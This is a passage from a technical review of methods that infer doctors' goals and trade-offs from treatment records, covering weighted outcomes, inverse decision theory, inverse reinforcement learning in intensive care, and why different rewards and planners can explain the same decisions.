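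In an earlier preprint of the paper, Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) also applied the method to depression and the side effects of treatment, and the results give a further reason for caution. The estimated weight on depression was 0.798 when the probability of choosing the best treatment was fixed, but 0.034 when that probability could vary between patients. From the same decisions, doctors appeared to care mostly about depression in the first analysis and almost entirely about side effects in the second. The match rates were 46% and 48%, and when doctors' choices are this close to chance under the best-fitting weight, very different weights can fit almost equally well.

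### Choosing a radiation dose

Many treatments, including vasopressors, involve a choice of dose and not just a choice between two options. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment*, extend the approach to doses. They assume that

probability of dose a ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a),

where β is now a single number that measures how reliably doctors choose good doses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and their decisions contain no information about the weight. As β grows, they concentrate on the best doses.

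Wang and Wang's formula is more realistic about mistakes in one respect, because it implies that the worse a dose is, the less likely doctors are to choose it. Luckett and colleagues let the chance of a mistake depend on the patient's characteristics, but not directly on how much worse the wrong choice would be. Wang and Wang's formula also implies that doctors are equally likely to choose either of two doses with the same utility. That seems doubtful where a protocol recommends one of them, because doctors may choose the standard dose out of habit.

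Wang and Wang applied the method to 80 patients who had received radiotherapy for a total of 121 tumours. A higher dose makes a tumour less likely to grow back but does more damage to the liver. The data are unusually valuable because the trade-off was recorded in a utility table, which gave 100% to a patient with neither problem, 60% to one whose tumour grew back, 40% to one with liver damage, and 0% to one with both. This corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on avoiding liver damage and 0.4 on controlling the tumour.

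From the doses alone, the method estimated a weight of 0.55 on avoiding liver damage. Wang and Wang call this "pretty close" to 0.6, and it is encouraging that the method came within 0.05 of a written trade-off. But their 95% confidence interval, 0.525 to 0.586, excludes 0.6. The doctors may have departed slightly from the table, or the interval may be too narrow. The latter is plausible because Wang and Wang assume their outcome models are correct, and the effects of dose are hard to estimate accurately from 80 patients.

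The estimate of β was 28.8, so if one dose had an expected utility 5 percentage points higher than another, doctors would be about four times as likely to choose it. Their decisions were clearly better than random, which may be why this application worked so much better than the one on bipolar disorder.

The learned policy scored 84.0% under the recorded weight of 0.6, compared with 82.4% for the doctors and 75.1% for random doses. Most of the policy's small lead over the doctors came from a lower estimated rate of tumour regrowth (17.3% against 20.9%). Wang and Wang also found weak evidence that doctors put more weight on controlling larger tumours (p-values of 0.07 and 0.10).

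### Ranking outcomes instead of weighting them

It is hard to avoid weighing tumour control against harm in a case like this. Wang and Wang point out that if a higher dose always controls the tumour better and always does more harm, no dose is worse than another on both outcomes. Ruling out only the doses that are worse on both would therefore eliminate none.

Instead of weighting the outcomes, a doctor might rank them, putting survival first and considering side effects only when the difference in survival is small, say less than 6 points. She would withhold the drug from the first patient above, who gains 5 points of survival, and give it to the second, who gains 10. These are the same two decisions that implied a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, so we can't tell from them whether she uses weights or a ranking.

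A third patient could distinguish the two. Suppose the drug would raise this patient's survival by 4 points and severe side effects by 1 point. A doctor with any weight above 0.2 would give the drug. The doctor who ranks outcomes would withhold it, because 4 points is below her cut-off and she would therefore choose based on side effects. A researcher who had assumed a weight would record her decision as a mistake.

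A ranking can be easier to explain to patients and doctors than a weight of 0.7, but someone still has to choose the order and the cut-off.

### Why close decisions reveal the most

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a related problem called inverse decision theory, in which the doctor is unsure what is wrong with the patient and must trade off two kinds of mistake. In their example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If q is the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor knows, the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c.

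Suppose a doctor treats a patient with a 15% probability of a heart attack but not one with an 8% probability. Her c is then between 0.08 and 0.15, so she regards a missed heart attack as roughly 6 to 12 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor would treat everyone who was having a heart attack and nobody else. Any other competent doctor would do the same, whatever their views on the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c in this case, however many decisions it has. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary to infer a doctor's preferences, even though it might seem to make them harder to infer.

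They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p·ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and an estimate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes 185 decisions. If patients near the threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes 1,845. Thousands of easy cases may thus add very little. Luckett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, whose precision depends largely on patients for whom the two treatments are almost equally good.

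A researcher can concentrate on the close decisions, but these are also the ones that a small unrecorded detail, such as how the patient looked, is most likely to have changed.

The calculation above assumes that the doctor applies the best rule for her c. Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who ignore some of the available information, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the researcher knows which information the doctor uses, c is about as easy to estimate as before. If not, the researcher needs a further technical assumption, and the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the researcher assumes only that the doctor's rule is nearly as good as the best one, without saying how it falls short, even unlimited data won't determine c.

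This last result matters for any claim that doctors are approximately optimal, because the estimate depends on what kind of mistakes the researcher assumes they make. Laidlaw and Russell criticise models in which people make only random errors, because these models can't represent someone who makes the same mistake every time. Wang and Wang's formula is one such model. Laidlaw and Russell's own results require the researcher to know the true probability of a heart attack given what each doctor saw, which is rarely possible with hospital records.

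### The doctor's weights or the patient's?

Inverse decision theory estimates the preferences of the person who decides, here the doctor. Luckett and colleagues apply similar reasoning to doctors' decisions but interpret the weights as the patient's, because they assume that doctors try to do what is best by each patient's own preferences.

The two interpretations can lead to different conclusions, and the decisions alone can't show which is right. Suppose that a method finds different weights for patients with and without health insurance. Laidlaw and Russell discuss such a difference as a possible sign that the doctor is treating one group unfairly. Luckett and colleagues include insurance among the characteristics that can affect w(X), so they would interpret it as a difference in what patients want.

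Even if doctors follow their patients' wishes, w(X) can vary only with characteristics in the records. Two women of the same age with the same medical history get the same weight, even if one wants every possible treatment and the other wants to go home. Doctors also can't follow wishes they don't know, and in the German intensive care units described earlier, doctors knew the patient's wishes in only about three in five cases.

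In the radiotherapy study, Wang and Wang assume that doctors first find out what each patient prefers and then choose a dose to match. But the recorded weight of 0.6 came from clinical experts. The estimate of 0.55 is therefore some evidence that the method can recover the trade-off behind doctors' decisions, but it is little evidence of whether patients agreed with that trade-off.

### Asking patients directly

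Asking patients is a more direct way to learn what they want. The hypothetical woman of 70 could say whether she would take a drug that raised her chance of survival by 10 percentage points and her risk of severe side effects by 15, and then whether she would take one that raised them by 5 and 20. If she accepts the first and refuses the second, her weight on survival is between 0.6 and 0.8. This is the same range as before, but the weight is now certainly her own and doesn't depend on her doctor's skill or beliefs.

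Butler and colleagues (2018) developed a method that, as Wang and Wang describe it, estimates each patient's preferences from a questionnaire and then looks for the treatment policy that best serves them. In *Precision Medicine*, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) also include preferences among the patient characteristics that a policy can use to tailor treatment.

Wang and Wang object that this approach ignores what doctors' decisions could add, and that a well-designed questionnaire is often not feasible. Luckett and colleagues also think good questionnaires are hard to construct, and note that many areas of medicine don't routinely collect patients' preferences. Laidlaw and Russell worry that people may find it hard to judge trade-offs in the abstract, so their answers may not match what they would choose in practice.

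These objections are reasonable, but the results on bipolar disorder suggest that inferring preferences from doctors' decisions can be even less reliable. For future patients who are well enough to answer, asking them seems better. Sepsis is harder, because many patients in intensive care are too ill to fill in a questionnaire, and researchers can no longer ask the patients in old records.

Patients' answers also wouldn't establish what their doctors were trying to do. If the woman of 70 puts a weight of 0.7 on survival and her doctor acts on a weight of 0.9, her answers can show that the doctor's decisions don't serve her preferences, but not whether the doctor misunderstood her, overruled her or never asked.

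## Can a goal be inferred from a whole course of treatment?

Doctors in intensive care usually make several decisions about each patient. If a 70-year-old woman gets a vasopressor at 2 a.m., her doctor may be thinking more about the rest of the night than the next four hours. A method that analyzes each dose separately doesn't account for this, and can produce a wrong estimate of how reluctant the doctor is to give the drug.

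Inverse reinforcement learning takes the later consequences into account. It starts with the doctors' decisions and searches for a reward that would explain them.

### Working backwards from the doses

The researcher first chooses the features that the reward may depend on and gives each an unknown weight. In an invented example with two features, a patient has low blood pressure and two four-hour steps remain. Her pressure has an 80% chance of being normal by the end of a step if she gets a vasopressor, and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Once her pressure is normal, it stays normal and she needs no more of the drug. The reward is −1 for each step that ends with low pressure and −c for each step on the drug. The unknown c is how much the doctor minds four hours of vasopressor, compared with four hours of low pressure.

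In the second step, the action value is −0.2 − c with the drug and −0.7 without it, so giving the drug is better if c is below 0.5. In the first step, the drug also makes low pressure in the second step less likely, so a doctor who made no mistakes would give it at any c below 0.85. A researcher who analysed the first dose as a single decision would wrongly conclude that c was below 0.5.

Real doctors do make mistakes, so the researcher assumes only that they take better actions more often:

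probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(α × Q(s, a)).

This is Wang and Wang's formula for radiation doses, with α for the doctors' reliability and the action value Q in place of the expected utility, so that the consequences of later decisions count too. The researcher calculates it with the "soft" Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the states that may follow)

V(s) = (1/α) × log(sum over all actions of exp(α × Q(s, a)))

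probability of a in s = exp(α × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first equation is the rule for action values described earlier, except that V takes the place of the value of the best action. V is a soft maximum, always slightly higher than the best action's value and closer to it when α is large. In a short course, the researcher can solve the equations backwards from the last step. With α = 4 and no discounting, the example gives these probabilities:

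| Dislike of the drug (c) | Doctor treats in first step | Doctor treats in second step, if pressure is still low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 12% |

Suppose doctors treat 70 of 100 such patients in the first step. About 35 patients still have low pressure afterwards, and doctors treat 14 of them. Of the three values, 0.6 fits by far the best, and makes these decisions about 500 million times as likely as 0.2 does. A real search would also try the values in between to estimate α.

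Some methods compare totals, called *feature expectations*, instead of probabilities. In the example, the average patient spends 0.84 steps on the drug and about 0.53 steps with low pressure. If the best policy under a candidate reward led to the same totals, it would earn the same return as the doctors, whatever the reward's weights. These methods therefore adjust the weights until the policy's totals are close to the doctors'.

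### When only stored records are available

To compare totals, a researcher working from stored data has to estimate what would happen under each candidate policy. Even the example's 80% and 30% would have to come from the records.

In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) train a neural network to estimate the totals from stored data. The estimates are badly biased for policies that differ greatly from what doctors did, so the researchers start the search with a policy that imitates the doctors. In their sepsis data, the search did not converge without this start.

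Riachi and colleagues point out that the extrapolation problem arises again in every round, since each new candidate reward requires learning a new policy. They suggest rejecting any reward whose policy takes actions that doctors rarely or never took. This safeguard is reasonable, but it also rules out some goals that doctors may have held and pursued badly.

Errors in the estimated effects of treatment also change the inferred goal. Suppose sicker patients get more vasopressor, which makes the drug appear to raise the chance of normal blood pressure by 30 percentage points instead of 50. Doctors who give it often will then seem less reluctant to use it than they are. A doctor's unusual belief about the drug causes the same problem, as it does with single decisions.

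Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, make the untried treatments part of the reward. They first train a model to predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment, given her whole history. The reward is then a weighted sum of the predictions, such as

r = w₁ × expected tumour size + w₂ × expected side effects.

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each, and a larger w₁ in absolute terms means more aggressive treatment. The prediction model must correct for how doctors choose treatments, so unrecorded information is a problem here too. Bica and colleagues offer the formula as a description of how doctors effectively behave, without claiming that doctors calculate anything like it.

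### Ventilators and sedatives

An early medical application concerns when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give them. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used 707 MIMIC-III admissions of patients sedated with propofol, keeping 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of propofol to give.

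Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital advised on the parts of the reward. The researchers first tried matching totals, but that algorithm never converged. They then used a Bayesian method to estimate seven weights between 0 and 1. The method starts by treating all weights as equally plausible and moves through possible combinations at random, favouring those that make the doctors' decisions more likely. The weights below add up to 1, so seven equally important terms would each have a weight of about 0.14.

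| Part of the reward | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within set ranges | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in these measurements | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it while oxygen measures are outside the guideline | 0.08 |
| Remaining on it for another step | 0.28 |
| Going onto it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors cared most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. They checked their estimated weights for these goals by training a policy on them and comparing its decisions with the doctors'. The two agreed on ventilation 99.7% of the time and on sedation 54.2% of the time. But a policy trained with seven equal weights agreed 99.6% and 53.9% of the time, so the comparison gives almost no reason to prefer the estimated weights. Policies trained with three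 sets of random weights agreed with doctors much less often, so the doctors' decisions rule out some trade-offs.

The agreement on ventilation is also less impressive than it looks, because patients seldom go on or off a ventilator and the state already includes whether a patient is on one. If a patient comes off once in a day, predicting no change at every ten-minute step would be right 143 times out of 144, or 99.3% of the time. Riachi and colleagues make a similar objection and ask for measures that account for how rare the changes are.

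A more basic problem is that the sign of the largest weight is unclear. The text describes the term it applies to, remaining on the ventilator, as a cost, but the printed formula adds that term, which would make every further step on the ventilator a reward. This may be a misprint. However, the three random sets of weights that agreed with doctors on only 35 to 46% of ventilation decisions all gave this term less weight than staying off the ventilator, while the two sets that agreed more than 99% of the time gave it at least as much. That pattern is easier to explain if both terms were rewards, in which case the largest weight means the opposite of what Yu and colleagues say.

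They also tested the policy separately on patients whose care they classed as expert, meaning one intubation and successful breathing trials. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for these patients and 63.4% for patients intubated more than once, whose care they classed as non-expert. If the reward captured what good doctors were trying to do, one would expect the policy to match expert care more often than non-expert care.

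### Vasopressors, blood pressure and antibiotics

Lee and colleagues studied what doctors are trying to achieve with vasopressors in sepsis, a question closer to the AI Clinician. They used data from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III, with 46 variables and five dose bands. The policy trained on their inferred reward chose the same band as the doctors 79% of the time, about as often as the imitation policy they started from (80%). Two older inverse methods that started from the same policy matched the doctors' choice 39% and 36% of the time.

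Random choice, which matched 20% of the time, is a weak baseline. In the AI Clinician's similar cohort, only about a third of admissions involved a vasopressor, so a rule of never giving one would probably match well over half the decisions.

The inferred reward penalised doing nothing when blood pressure or platelets were low or the heart rate was high, and favoured a large dose instead. Lee and colleagues report that clinical experts found these patterns sensible. This shows the reward agrees with ordinary practice, but a doctor trying to save the patient's life and one who just wants a normal blood pressure would both give vasopressors in these situations.

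A reward that depends directly on the dose may also do little more than restate the policy. In the extreme case, a reward of +1 for whatever doctors usually do would fit nearly every decision, but we would learn nothing from it about their reasons.

*Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes an adversarial method for inferring a reward from stored data on patients with low blood pressure. One model generates treatments, another is trained to distinguish them from the doctors' real ones, and the second model's output supplies the reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted a reward that people could interpret and that reproduced the doctors' treatments.

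The form of the reward affects how well a goal can be inferred. A linear reward gives the same value to raising blood pressure from 50 to 60 mmHg as to raising it from 90 to 100, although a doctor who aims for 65 would care only about the first. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) criticises linear rewards, including the one used by Bica and colleagues, because they often contradict clinical thresholds. It proposes an additive model, in which each variable can have its own curve.

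Bica and colleagues first tested their method on 10,000 simulated courses of cancer treatment, for which they knew the true weights. These were −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects. Their method recovered the weights better than the alternatives they tried. A version that used only the patient's present condition, without her history, failed to recover them.

They then applied it to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by lowering the white blood cell count. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70 to 78% for the alternatives.

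Bica and colleagues note that these weights fit medical guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count can indicate infection. But doctors presumably give antibiotics to cure the infection, and watch the temperature as a sign of whether the drug is working. If the policy could also choose paracetamol, it might lower the fever and collect the reward while the infection got worse. The reward was a sum of predicted measurements one step ahead, so it had no term for whether the patient lived.

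### Goals with an order, and goals that change

These studies mostly assume that doctors pursue one fixed goal and do it fairly well. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, lists the assumptions behind the approach: doctors' decisions must be optimal or nearly so, they must reflect a coherent reward, and the records must cover enough of them. Several researchers have tried to relax some of these assumptions.

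In 2022, Hüyük and colleagues proposed a way to infer goals that a person ranks in strict order of priority, such as survival above side effects. Even a whole course of treatment may not be enough to distinguish such a ranking from a weighted sum. In the vasopressor example, a doctor who puts normal blood pressure first but ignores expected gains below 0.55 steps would treat in the first step, where the expected gain is at least 0.6, but not in the second, where it is 0.5. A doctor with c = 0.6 who made no mistakes would do the same.

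Changes of goal, such as a move to comfort care, are a more serious problem in intensive care. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients in the example have doctors who mind the drug very little (c = 0.2). The other 20 are under comfort care and get no vasopressors, and 3 more patients move to comfort care before the second step. Doctors would then treat about 69 patients in the first step and about 14 of the 35 with low pressure in the second. These are almost exactly the numbers that implied c = 0.6, but no doctor here has that value.

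A researcher could allow for this by fitting two sets of weights and a probability of switching between them. The pattern within each patient would help, because patients under comfort care would never get the drug. Bica and colleagues use fixed weights and leave weights that change over time to future work. For patients with a recorded order for comfort care, a simpler solution is to split the course at the time of the order, so that the researcher would not have to infer that part of the goal from the doses.

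### Removing the decisions that don't fit

If some doctors treat patients badly, a reward inferred from all their decisions will partly reflect the mistakes. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, try to remove the bad decisions before inferring the goal. They identify them by comparing each doctor's decisions with those of other doctors. They don't use outcomes because some doctors get sicker patients.

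They used MIMIC-IV data from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted each group's measurements into 200 states. The method has three stages.

1. They infer a reward from all the courses of treatment.
2. For every decision, they compare the expected reward of the doctor's action with that of the best action under the inferred reward. They average the shortfall over the course and remove the courses with the largest shortfalls, half of them in the main analysis.
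3. They infer a new reward from the courses that remain.

This makes sense if mistakes are scattered and most doctors are right. If one doctor in ten forgets a drug, the other nine are a good guide to what the tenth intended. The main reason Bovenzi and colleagues give for removing whole courses is that a course with a few known mistakes may also contain unnoticed ones.

But the method can't distinguish a mistake from a disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 doctors give too much fluid, which the AI Clinician's developers consider a common error, and 30 give the right amount. The first reward will mostly reflect the 70. The 30 will then have the largest shortfalls, and the researcher will remove them as poor doctors. The second reward will fit the remaining courses better, and the consensus will look stronger. The same would happen if the 30 were following their patients' refusals of treatment.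 In both cases the fit improves because the 30 were removed, which isn't evidence that their decisions were bad.

An independent measure of quality could avoid this circularity. Bovenzi and colleagues checked whether the patients they removed were more likely to have died in hospital, and found no relationship in either group (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure, p = 0.51 for sepsis). They argue that death is only one outcome and that patients start out in different conditions. Both points are fair, and a doctor can make poor decisions without causing a death. But this was their only check against something outside the reward, and it did not support the idea that the removed courses contained worse care.

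They also report that courses with large shortfalls tended to end in states with a low reward, but the reward comes from the same inference, so this is not an independent check. A comparison with random removal is more useful. Removing half the courses at random hardly changed the states that the method rated worst in patients with low blood pressure, whereas removing those with the largest shortfalls raised the average lactate in those states from 4.5 to 5.3. The smaller sample alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, but this doesn't show that the removed decisions were mistakes.

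Another problem with the sepsis results is that patients in the 25 states with the highest rewards after the removal were breathing 100% oxygen on average. No doctor aims for that, since a healthy person breathes air with 21% oxygen. The average in the 25 lowest-rated states was 94%, so the 100% figure may come from how the researchers processed the data. Either way, this reward is hard to accept as a description of what doctors want.

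Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that the first reward introduces bias and suggest repeating the analysis from several random starting points and removing fewer courses at a time. This would help if the first reward were wrong by chance, but not where most doctors share an error, because every starting point would lead back to the same majority.

Tan and colleagues' method, which learns a reward from discharge summaries, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't assume that every recorded decision was good.

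### What researchers have done with the rewards

Yu and colleagues hope that inferred weights will lead to better treatment protocols, and Yu and Huang's sepsis policies, described earlier, used a reward built partly in this way. Riachi and colleagues argue that if a reward is inferred by assuming that doctors already act optimally, a policy trained on it has little room to improve on them. Learning only from patients who did well would avoid copying some mistakes but would also remove many of the sickest patients. Yu and colleagues made a similar choice when they left out patients who weren't successfully discharged. Riachi and colleagues still think an inferred reward can be a useful starting point for designing one by hand.

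Others want to use these methods to compare care. Bica and colleagues suggest auditing how aggressively different institutions treat patients. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, propose learning a policy from the treatment of one group of sepsis patients, such as men, and applying it to another, such as women. A gap between the policy and the second group's treatment could reveal unequal care, but it could also reflect differences in illness or in patients' wishes that the data don't contain.

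Bovenzi and colleagues infer that Black patients would benefit more than white patients from consensus treatment. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients lost slightly more reward than white patients when their care departed from the consensus (a difference of 0.0098 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.026). They measure benefit by the inferred reward, not by survival or recovery, so their conclusion depends on the consensus being right. Unequal care is still a real possibility, and they cite other research that has found it.

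None of these studies shows that doctors recognised the inferred goal as their own. Lee and colleagues asked clinical experts whether the patterns were sensible. Bica and colleagues compared their weights with guidelines. Yu and colleagues report no check of the weights by clinicians, although clinicians had helped design the terms. Asking the doctors who made the decisions would be difficult with MIMIC, because the records are anonymised and some are more than 20 years old. A hospital could ask doctors treating current patients to write down their aim when they choose a dose, then compare their answers with the reward inferred from the doses alone.

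## Why do the same decisions fit several goals?

An inferred reward could predict every dose correctly and still differ from the aims the doctors would have written down, because different rewards can favour the same treatments. A researcher who doesn't know how well a doctor chooses can also explain the same decision by a different goal or by a different level of competence. And the doctor may have acted on something that was not recorded. More records of the same kind would not solve any of these problems.

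### Different rewards, same best treatment

Doubling a reward, or adding the same amount to every patient's return, doesn't change any decision. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard such changes as unproblematic because they preserve the order of preference. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if treatment can't affect the number of steps. Under the NEWS2 reward described earlier, an invented patient who died quickly scored higher than one who recovered slowly, and adding 1 to every step would reverse their order.

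A less obvious change is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is a potential of the kind described earlier. We saw that this leaves the best policy unchanged. For inference, it also matters that the gaps between actions stay the same. If V is the value under the original reward, the value under the new one is V(s) − Φ(s). The new action values are therefore

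Q′(s, a) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))]

= average of [r + γV(s′)] − Φ(s)

= Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

provided that Φ is zero at the end of the course. Every action in state s shifts by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Doctors who make random mistakes would also choose each dose as often as before, because in the usual formula the probabilities depend only on the differences between action values.

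Take the earlier example of a patient with low blood pressure and two four-hour steps left. The reward was −1 for each step that ended with low pressure and −c for each step on a vasopressor. Let Φ be −2 for low pressure with two steps left, −1 for low pressure with one step left, and 0 otherwise. The new reward has no penalty for low pressure. Instead it gives a bonus when pressure returns to normal, +2 in the first step or +1 in the second, and still subtracts c for the drug. With c = 0.6 and a doctor who makes no mistakes, the action values are:

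| Decision while pressure is low | Penalty for low pressure | Bonus for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First step, drug | −0.94 | 1.06 |
| First step, no drug | −1.19 | 0.81 |
| Second step, drug | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second step, no drug | −0.70 | 0.30 |

Under both rewards, the drug is better by 0.25 in the first step and worse by 0.10 in the second. One reward seems to describe a doctor who worries about the harm from low pressure, and the other a doctor who wants to get the pressure reading back to normal, but no one could tell the two apart from a record of their doses.

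The potential can be V. With the soft equations from the previous section, the new reward for an action, averaged over the next states, is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals (1/α) × log(probability that doctors choose a in s). In the example with α = 4, this gives −0.10 for the drug and −0.28 for no drug in the first step. This is a version of the previous section's uninformative reward for doing whatever doctors usually do, and it fits the decisions exactly as well as the original reward.

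### Which conclusions survive

The best treatment in each state is the same under all these rewards, and so is the ranking of two policies for the same patients. Adding a potential shifts both policies' values by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. Rescaling changes only the size of the gap.

A policy's percentage gain over clinicians changes when the same constant is added to every patient's return. If Xu and colleagues had added 100 to each return, their best medR policy for sepsis would have been about 93% better than the clinicians instead of 77.3%.

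Claims about which conditions doctors like or dislike are also unreliable, because replacing a penalty for being in a state with a bonus for leaving it can produce the same decisions. Researchers often avoid this problem by allowing only a few features, such as low blood pressure and drug use. The weights may then be unique, but only because the researchers excluded the alternatives in advance.

Other pairs of goals lead to the same decisions only as long as the available treatments stay the same. If a new drug raised blood pressure without saving lives, for example, doctors who want normal pressure would choose differently from doctors who want survival. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in theory, observing optimal decisions under every possible set of treatment effects would remove this kind of ambiguity. No hospital could arrange that, but a change in the available drugs might help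 a little.

### Goals and competence

Suppose a doctor withholds a vasopressor from a patient with low blood pressure. She may want to spare the patient the drug and be choosing well, or she may want the patient to live and underestimate what the drug can do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the number of such explanations is unlimited. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

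For any policy and any reward, there is provably a planner that turns the reward into that policy. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. The theorem assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer wouldn't help identify the person's reward.

One might hope to rule out strange planners by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They then give three explanations that are nearly as short as possible:

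- The doctor wants nothing, and follows π regardless.
- The doctor wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it.
- The doctor wants to avoid what π prescribes, but always picks the action she wants least.

Each of these explanations needs a program for the policy π and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because the planner and the reward together have to generate π. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. We can't even use simplicity to determine whether a doctor wants her patients to live, because reversing both her goal and the way she pursues it produces the same decisions and adds almost nothing to the program.

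Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But it's hard to see how a researcher could justify such a language without already knowing which explanation was right.

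If we assume that doctors choose nearly as well as possible for their goals, we can rule out explanations that nobody believes, such as that doctors want their patients to die but repeatedly choose the wrong treatment for that goal. But the assumption also rules out a realistic explanation, that the doctor who withheld the vasopressor underestimated how much it would help. We would have to conclude that she wanted to spare the patient the drug, even if she had in fact misjudged it.

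Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example that is closer to the medical problem. Alice has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win the money and trust her cards, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but each comes with a belief that leads to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the way Alice reached her decision could reveal which goal she had. Similarly, asking a doctor what she expected the drug to do might help reveal her goal.

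### Learning the mistakes from data

Armstrong and Mindermann think that a few assumptions about goals and rationality, combined with enough data, could make it possible to infer the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them.

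The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make it produce the observed behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also needed either to know the person's rewards in some of the tasks or to assume that the person was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the data.

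The table shows the result of acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible result, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| How the researchers obtained the planner | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people take better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
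| Learned it with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Without some assumption about goals or competence, the inferred rewards were almost useless, even with 8,000 examples (last row), as expected from the impossibility result. With either assumption, learning people's biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong biases.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed, because the neural network was a poor planner. For simulated people who were optimal, an exact planner achieved 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. The exact planner also did better for most of the biased people if they made no random errors. When they did make random errors, it sometimes did far worse, falling to 8.7% in two cases.

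Hospitals could adapt the tasks with known rewards by giving doctors written cases with a stated goal, such as survival for 90 days, and learning what mistakes the doctors make. They could then allow for those mistakes when inferring goals from real records. This would only work if doctors make the same mistakes with real patients as on paper, and Shah and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in their study very strong.

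### Separating skill from preference in radiology

The best medical evidence that goals and competence can be partly separated comes from *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021), a study of 3,199 radiologists who read 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Some diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others. They may have been more afraid of missing it, which is a preference, or worse at recognising it, which is a lack of skill.

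The method compares two numbers for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who were not diagnosed at first but were diagnosed within the next ten days.

In an invented example, three radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients. Adams diagnoses 90 and misses 10. Baker diagnoses 120 and misses 5, so she may be just as skilled as Adams but more worried about misses. Clark also diagnoses 120 but misses 15. With Adams's skill, she could have diagnosed 120 and missed no more than 10, so she must be less skilled than Adams, whatever her preferences.

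The comparison only works if the three radiologists have similar patients. If Clark's patients were more likely to have pneumonia, she could diagnose more and miss more without being less skilled. In these hospitals, an X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so the assignment was close to random once the researchers had allowed for the time and place of the visit. They checked this by comparing 77 characteristics of the patients and X-ray orders across radiologists. The differences were small overall and negligible in 44 of the 104 hospital groups. Near-random assignment should also balance characteristics that nobody recorded, which statistical adjustment can't do.

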